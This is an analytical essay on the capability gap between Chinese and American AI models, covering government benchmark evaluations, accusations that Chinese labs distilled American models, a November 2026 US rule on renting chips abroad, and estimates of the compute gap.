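CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but by May 2026 it had found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI found a much larger difference between V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' listed prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

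The British results help check for bias, although Britain is a close American ally and worked with CAISI on the K3 assessment. In separate tests, both institutes found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to Opus 4.6's. Their agreement makes it unlikely that deliberate bias explains the lag, at least in cybersecurity.

### Chinese models released since August 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model came third on ExploitBench among those the company tested, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. If outsiders confirm those flaws, they would be better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because the models could not have learned previously undiscovered flaws from their training data.

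Z.ai's previous claims are a reason for caution. The company had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI then scored the model at 42% on PortBench, below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored.

NIST's list of updates shows that it has since looked at GLM-5.3 as well. As of December 2026, the list had no entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so claims about how close those two models are to the frontier still rest on their developers' scores and private companies' rankings.

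## Training on the answers of American models

Government tests can show what Kimi K3 can do, but not how it acquired its abilities. Suppose two models each solve 60% of a set of coding tasks. One developer worked out how to train a model for such tasks, while the other trained on solutions collected from a stronger model. The difference hardly matters to anyone worried about what the models could do today, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, because if the stronger model's owner stopped selling access, the second developer would have to find another source of solutions or learn to produce its own.

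The second developer relied on distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. If distillation matters as much as they believe, the four-to-eight-month lag on most tests partly reflects how fast Chinese developers can copy, so it is a poor guide to how fast they would advance alone.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

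In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities inside a "teacher". Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training on those probabilities and training on the finished text minimise different quantities:

$$L_{\text{probabilities}}=-\sum_{w}p(w)\,\log q(w),\qquad L_{\text{text}}=-\log q(w^{*})$$

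Here *p(w)* is the teacher's probability for the token *w*, *q(w)* is the student's, and *w\** is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives "but" 70%, "yet" 20% and "though" 10%, and then writes "but". Training on the probabilities teaches the student how likely the other two words were, while training on the text alone teaches it only that "but" came next. From text alone, the student would need about 1,600 samples from the same point to estimate the probability of "yet" to within roughly one percentage point, although in practice it also learns from similar passages elsewhere.

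A developer can get full probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains that American companies' paid services don't provide enough of these probabilities. Chinese developers who use those services therefore have to train on text. Lambert would call this "synthetic data", and considers it perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving any model.

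*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, also describes developers using a strong model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade another model's answers. Grading matters for RL on long tasks. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still has all its features after a rewrite.

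Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that this broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected the outputs of OpenAI's models.

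In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, against operators it linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington policy group, gives the figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. SCSP stresses that all these counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

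The last column of the table uses Lambert's assumption that an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. He made it for the February figures, so the estimate for Alibaba is only rough.

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content | 1.5–3.8 billion |
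| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | 288–720 billion |

DeepSeek's share is tiny, although Anthropic listed the company first. Lambert suspects that a small team was responsible and expects the data to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That seems right for general ability, but a few billion well-chosen tokens could still teach a narrow skill. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into a smaller model takes only about 4 billion tokens.

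CNAS exaggerates in the other direction. It argues that even a third of the tokens in the February accusation would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". But by its own estimates of 6.4 billion tokens for that set and 150 to 400 billion for the total from Claude, a third would be eight to 21 times as large. The companies also didn't take equal shares, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than the R1 set.

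In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Fable 5 had been out for less than six weeks when Moonshot announced K3, whereas pretraining the much smaller DeepSeek-V3 took almost two months. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers in the last stages of K3's training, but hardly in most of its pretraining. It could have used answers from earlier Claude models sooner.

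Six weeks may be long enough to make a difference in post-training. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### How Beijing and outside researchers responded

China's government rejected the claim about Moonshot and insisted that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Days later, China's commerce ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). American companies could distil Chinese models more thoroughly than Chinese companies can distil American ones, because an open-weight model gives its user the probability of every possible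 next token.

Some researchers outside government were also sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes specialists who pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, and some who noted K3's own technical innovations.

The two governments discussed the matter in Chengdu that month. American officials warned that some of the activity might amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

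### What Chinese documents confirm

The account of the Chengdu meeting comes from a Reuters investigation published on AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The investigation draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, several of which openly describe using American models.

- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further.
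- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, which helped them train a smaller model to organise such work.

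Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. An earlier Reuters review, summarised in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), found the same practice in more than 80 papers and patents by researchers linked to the armed forces. These researchers wanted small specialised models that could run on local computers.

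The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. They don't instruct companies to copy American models.

These papers are the strongest evidence in the dispute because the researchers describe their own work. They establish that Chinese companies and universities train models on the outputs of American models. However, the three projects used old or modest teacher models and mostly small student models, so they don't show that the practice explains the abilities of a leading model such as K3.

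Anthropic's claim is plausible but harder to check, because only Anthropic holds most of the technical records behind it. Anthropic says it used these records to link the February campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, and in some cases to specific researchers. It also says industry partners saw some of the same activity. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long argued for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people explain Chinese progress.

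Whether the exchanges made the finished models much better is a separate question. Anthropic claims they did, writing that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It has also written that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, and that they stay close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

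The timing doesn't settle how much copying helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, three points behind in January 2025 and nine behind in November 2025. The gap was already small a year before Anthropic's first accusation, but earlier copying may have gone unreported.

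### How much distillation helps

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which trained several Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared the results by size.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
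| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of its teacher in competition mathematics. The smallest student solved fewer than half as many of those problems as the largest, and its score on graduate-level science was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. It still did well on MATH, an easier mathematics benchmark. A small student can evidently learn routine methods from a teacher, but it struggles with harder reasoning and with subjects that require a lot of knowledge.

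Size is less of a problem for the leading Chinese developers, whose models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, so the table is a better guide to what a company could run on a modest computer than to what Moonshot gained from Claude.

Epoch AI also estimated how much pretraining compute distillation could replace. The distilled Qwen models reached a given score on MATH with less pretraining compute by a factor of hundreds or more. On GPQA the reduction was only several-fold, which suggests that a single test can be very misleading. Epoch AI guesses that the reduction is also several-fold for a broad range of abilities, but admits that its evidence is weak. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat rivals of similar size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for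 at most a sixfold reduction in that case. Another is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models behind them. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests.

Suppose distillation actually cuts the compute a developer needs to a quarter, and a Chinese developer has a tenth as much compute as an American rival. Distillation would then reduce the Chinese developer's effective disadvantage from tenfold to two and a half times. The American developer gains nothing comparable from the weaker Chinese models. Distillation is therefore one of the few methods that mainly help the developer that is behind, but it helps only with skills the teacher model already has.

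A model trained on another model's answers can surpass it if the developer adds something else. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of that lead to the company's good distillation from Opus.

CNAS argues indirectly that the benefit is large. It reasons that the accused companies are competent and face fierce competition, so putting so much effort into something that didn't work would be a "remarkable strategic error". But the effort may not have cost much. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, about what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. A company might well pay that for a moderate improvement.

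### Why agents still need their own training

There is a good case that people on all sides of the debate overstate how much distillation matters. A stronger model's answers are mainly starting material, and much of the later gain comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

Starting with a teacher model's worked examples does make reinforcement learning more efficient. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If it solves a type of problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 97%, so far less computing time is wasted.

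A developer without a teacher model can start more slowly by having its own model try each problem many times, keeping the correct attempts and training on those. DeepSeek skipped this step with R1-Zero and started directly with RL. The harder work after that is building varied tasks and checks that the model can't pass by cheating.

Lambert thinks RL on this scale makes distillation less useful than it used to be. Most of the computing power in RL goes into generating attempts by the model being trained, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Based on Chinese laboratories' published research, he thinks they are very good at running RL despite their shortage of chips. He believes distillation at the scale Anthropic described could meaningfully improve post-training but isn't crucial to it. He adds that choosing and using the data is itself a research problem, because training on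 a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse for reasons nobody anticipated.

American models could still contribute to RL in other ways. Anthropic believes that some developers wanted Claude to write tens of thousands of RL tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a judge in a live RL run. Using Claude to write tasks is more plausible. It could also matter more, because DeepSeek credited its tasks and environments for V4.1-Flash's post-training gains, though it has not said that any of those tasks came from an American model.

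The effect of losing access to American models also depends on how easily Chinese developers could replace what they now take from them. American laboratories learn from outsiders too, by paying experts to solve problems and write out their reasoning, and China has plenty of people who could do the same. CNAS points out that China's industry for supplying expert data and RL environments is underdeveloped, and takes this as a sign that Chinese developers rely on American models. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". But companies would have little reason to build such an industry while a cheaper source was available. If that is why the industry is underdeveloped, losing access would raise their costs and delay them for a while, but would not stop their progress.

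### Homegrown and US-derived capability

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to be able to slow down and spend more time on safety, even without an agreement with China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2026, they argue that for this purpose China's present lag matters less than what the gap would be if the Americans slowed down.

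They divide Chinese capability into two parts:

- Homegrown capability comes from domestic computing power, talent and data.
- US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, RL environments bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning researchers, and the help that American models give to people developing AI.

tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly has a significant effect and would be comparatively easy to reduce.

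The distinction is more useful than a single estimate of the lag in months, because two developers with the same lag could respond very differently to a slowdown in America. mtslive's newsletter article *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends mostly on access to American models, slowing the public release of those models might slow progress everywhere without a treaty. The writer admits that this is speculation and calls for a way to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

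Some contributions are hard to assign to either part. The work of a researcher who returned from the US, such as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, could count as US-derived or as domestic talent. Neither list includes published research, although both countries' models depend on the transformer, developed at Google, and on residual connections, developed at a laboratory in Beijing.

The parts also don't simply add up. Consider an imaginary developer that can use distilled data, its own RL, or both.

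| What the developer uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Distilled data only | 45 |
| Its own RL only | 50 |
| Both | 65 |

Distilled data adds five points when used without the other improvements, but removing it from the finished system lowers the score by 15. Distillation could therefore account for 20% or 60% of the total gain of 25 points, depending on which comparison is used. The 15-point loss is the relevant figure for forecasting the effect of losing access to American models, at least until the developer finds a substitute.

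### What could measure the division

The ideal experiment, according to CNAS, is to train the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. Outsiders lack the original model, its training data and the distilled answers, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chinese developer could run the experiment most easily but has little reason to publish the result.

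A university could run a smaller experiment by training one copy of an open American model on a frontier model's answers and another copy on its own correct attempts, then giving both the same amount of RL. Repeating this with models of different sizes would show whether any advantage from the frontier model's answers shrinks as models grow. The result might not apply to a system as large as K3, but it would be better than inferring the effect from test scores.

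Test scores alone can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. CNAS points out that Chinese models may be weaker on abstract puzzles either because science and coding are easier to distill or because developers with limited resources concentrated on useful skills. The Decoder similarly infers distillation from K3's weak results in cybersecurity, because Claude blocks the most advanced requests on that subject and would therefore provide few examples. But Moonshot may equally have given cybersecurity little attention.

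The order in which abilities appear would be more informative. Distillation couldn't explain an ability that a Chinese model had before any American developer offered it to the public. Dependence would be more likely if Chinese models repeatedly improved in exactly the skills of a new American release a few weeks after it came out. An assessor would need many such cases, because developers everywhere tend to work on the same problems at the same time.

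### Whether similar answers are evidence of copying

People often cite a Chinese model's resemblance to Claude as evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers. The model may use Claude's favourite phrases, lay out its answers in the same way or even give its name as Claude. Direct training on Claude's answers would produce all of these similarities, but they can also arise in other ways. The web now contains a great deal of text written by American models, and DeepSeek found that some of it had ended up in V3's training data. A developer might also have distilled another Chinese model that had learned from Claude. And two good models will often give the same answer because it is correct.

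A shared feature is stronger evidence of copying when it is rarer among models that did not copy. Suppose 90% of models trained directly on Claude's answers use a certain phrase, as do 60% of other new models. Finding the phrase multiplies the odds of direct training by only 1.5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 60%. A mistake made by 90% of the directly trained models and 1% of the others would multiply the odds by 90, raising the same probability to about 99%. Unusual errors on new questions are therefore far better evidence than style, provided that nobody has published the errors online.

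Even a convincing match can't show how much the copying helped. A few thousand examples might change a model's style without making it more capable. A developer that used Claude only to grade answers or write tasks might also gain a lot without its model picking up any of Claude's style.

The best evidence of how much distillation matters may come when Chinese developers have less access to American models. If it is as important as American officials believe, the lag in agents and coding should grow within one or two model generations, especially for the developers who relied on distillation most. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. But the United States is also tightening its limits on chips, so a longer lag alone wouldn't show which restriction had caused it.

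## Computing power and the US rule of November 2026

The newest American limit on chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licences for large rentals of this kind. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

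### What the rule restricts

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its advanced American chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

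"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. All of a data centre's Chinese customers appear to share the allowance, and operators must count linked sites as one.

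The table shows how long some training jobs would take on 750 H100s, at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s when it trained V3.

| Job | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all training after the base model | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 14 months |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 12 years |

The allowance is enough for small experiments and for RL on the scale of R1, but not for pretraining a large current model. It would cover only two of the 320-chip groups that DeepSeek used to serve V3.

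Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and may still change the rule. BIS also restored or added licence requirements for sales of advanced chips to many countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on.

The rule's effect depends largely on enforcement, since the main test is what a supplier knows about the final user. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and a criminal investigation was still open when the new rule came out.

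The rule doesn't seem to affect American companies that host Chinese open-weight models for their own customers, because the computing power isn't going to a Chinese company. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that this hosting helps Chinese models spread. The rule therefore makes it harder to develop new Chinese models but does little to stop people abroad from using existing ones.

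### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two leading Chinese developers faced delays. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

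Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to at least 12 months if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. Constantin (2026) explains in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented machines abroad. Z.ai, by contrast, has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Moonshot is now trying to rent more capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. According to KIberblick, the technology news site The Information claims that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

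All of this comes from sources the reporters didn't name. Such sources can be good witnesses to a company's plans, and some of what they said is easy to check. Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5 in November. It released GLM-5.4 instead, on the 23rd, and built it on an existing model a quarter of the size. Moonshot's six-month release cycle also fits its record, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

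The sources are weaker evidence on causes. Only one person linked the GLM-5.5 delay to distillation safeguards, and even people inside the company could not easily know how fast the work would have gone without the safeguards. Large training runs also go wrong for technical reasons, as DeepSeek found with V4. The rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed its November date, because BIS announced it only in the middle of that month. Chinese companies may also have an incentive to blame the US government for product delays.

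The 12-month figure is a forecast for the worst case, in which Moonshot loses all its overseas access. Licences, the 750-chip allowance or weak enforcement could each preserve some of that access. There is a little independent evidence that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October on one index. The price may have fallen for other reasons.

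A longer interval between models would increase the lag even if each new model were as good as before. scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind the frontier at its launch. A model's lag grows by a month every month until its developer replaces it, so just before its successor arrived, K3 would be 11 months behind with a six-month interval and 17 months behind with a 12-month interval. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro reduce the lag between major releases.

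### How large the compute gap is

One way to measure the gap is to compare the largest data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, uses satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units and estimated how much heat these could remove, which gave them the power that the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of these buildings were in operation, and Cottier and Bye concluded that three were.

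They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out that the buildings probably contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the Horinger site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye looked for larger sites in China and found only two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

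However, the largest site is a poor guide to who has the best model. SpaceX isn't among the three companies usually placed at the frontier, and Epoch AI thinks SpaceX's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size. China could also spread its chips over many smaller sites, so its total supply matters more.

The gap in total supply is at least as large. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s. Adding the 600,000 910Bs it had sold, each with half the performance of a 910C, brings the total to the equivalent of about 920,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of 1.1 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

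Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Multiplying the two 2026 figures gives a gap in computing power of around 200-fold. This is far larger than the 25-fold estimate, so the two estimates must count Huawei's memory differently. Stocks of foreign memory may explain the difference.

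Part of the shortage comes from Beijing's own choices. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still better than most Chinese ones, but China had not officially cleared imports by early 2026, according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, though DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received conditional permission to buy some. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

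The gap in spending is smaller, at least between the big cloud companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Four American companies, including Microsoft, plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Start-ups have much less money. Z.ai, for example, raised $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Liu.

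The table also includes an estimate by Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that he gave it in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a meeting at Tsinghua University.

| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's yearly AI investment and Alibaba's | about 4.5 times |
| Anthropic's computing budget in 2025 and those of MiniMax and Z.ai combined | over 10 times |
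| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 times |
| Nvidia's output of computing power and Huawei's | about 25 times |
| Leading American laboratories and Chinese ones, according to Lin | 10 to 100 times |

Alibaba also gets less computing power per dollar than Microsoft, because it can't legally import the best chips. But Chinese laboratories have so far had more computing power than Huawei's chips alone would provide, because they also use Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, rent abroad or get from smugglers. If the new rule works, they will depend more on domestic production, where the American advantage is larger.

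### Training, experiments and inference

A developer divides its computing power between final training runs, experiments and serving its users, and a shortage doesn't affect all three equally. Lin told the AGI-Next meeting that serving users took up most of his team's computing power:

> "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand" (eWeek)

The next table is an invented example in which the follower has a tenth of the leader's total.

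| Use | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 50 | 6 | 8 times |
| Final training | 10 | 2 | 5 times |
| Experiments | 40 | 2 | 20 times |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 10 times |

The follower has to serve its customers and finish a competitive model, so it runs experiments with whatever computing power is left. The gap between the two companies would look half as large as it is if we compared only their final training runs, and twice as large if we compared only their experiments. Most companies keep secret how they divide their computing power, but Lin's account suggests that Alibaba had this kind of problem.

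Inference is the easiest of the three to move to Chinese chips. A request needs only a modest group of chips, and if one group fails, the software can send its users to another. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek's memory-saving designs should help, because memory is Huawei's worst shortage. Moving inference to Huawei chips also frees Nvidia chips for training.

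Ascend chips are in short supply, however. Shilov reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of chips have to work on the same job for weeks, and a software fault can stop them all. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, and will accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones.

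Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, notes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips are beginning to be used for training as well as inference. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. That many chips would have supplied enough raw computing power. Even if each did only a tenth of the work of an H100, together they would equal 5,000 H100s, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3. Keeping so many chips working together would be harder.

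The rule restricts some experiments more than others. Many fit within its 750-chip limit, and a company could run separate ones at separate sites. But a developer also has to test whether an idea still works at large scale, and that takes a run too big for the limit. The rule may therefore slow this testing more than the search for new ideas.

### Three ways to keep up with a tenth of the compute

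In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could make up the difference through efficiency. It asked whether each of three possibilities would help that laboratory more than its rivals.

A laboratory short of computing power has more reason to look for efficient methods, but one with plenty can test more ideas. Some new methods also bring larger gains at larger scale. The transformer is one, so companies that could afford big training runs gained more from it. Epoch AI expects laboratories with more computing power to find new methods faster, if anything.

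**Copying the leaders' methods** can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But the leaders can copy too, and a follower that has learned a method still has to train a new model. If training takes three months, the leaders have three more months to advance. Copying doesn't seem to spare a company much research either, judging by how much MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments.

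**Training on the leaders' models.** Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours developers who are behind, and Epoch AI guesses that it gives a several-fold saving. Epoch AI also warned that the leaders could keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers. The tighter safeguards that Reuters reported in November are a milder version of this. Moonshot responded by starting to distil models from Google and Meta, which suggests that one company's safeguards may do little while another's are weaker.

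Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it admits is limited, that these methods probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, although it doesn't rule out a large breakthrough. The weakest step in its argument is probably that it considers the three methods separately. If distillation saved a factor of four and faster copying saved a factor of 1.5 that the leaders couldn't match, a tenfold gap would shrink to a factor of 1.7. A very good team might overcome that, but both savings would have to benefit only the follower and apply to every important ability.

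The gap in computing power is also a premise of the argument. In April, Epoch AI listed cloud rental as one way Chinese laboratories might get more computing power. The November rule makes renting harder, so the case against their catching up is now somewhat stronger.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

The best evidence that efficiency can matter more than size comes from an American company, Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

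His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses for training, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the training total includes RL. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of this year's Claude models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

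China could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. Horinger's chips could complete one in about six weeks if they were as efficient as DeepSeek's H800s and all worked on the same job. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly a tenth as many operations. Kaplan says that many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26, so the difference in training compute between those models and V4-Pro may be less than tenfold.

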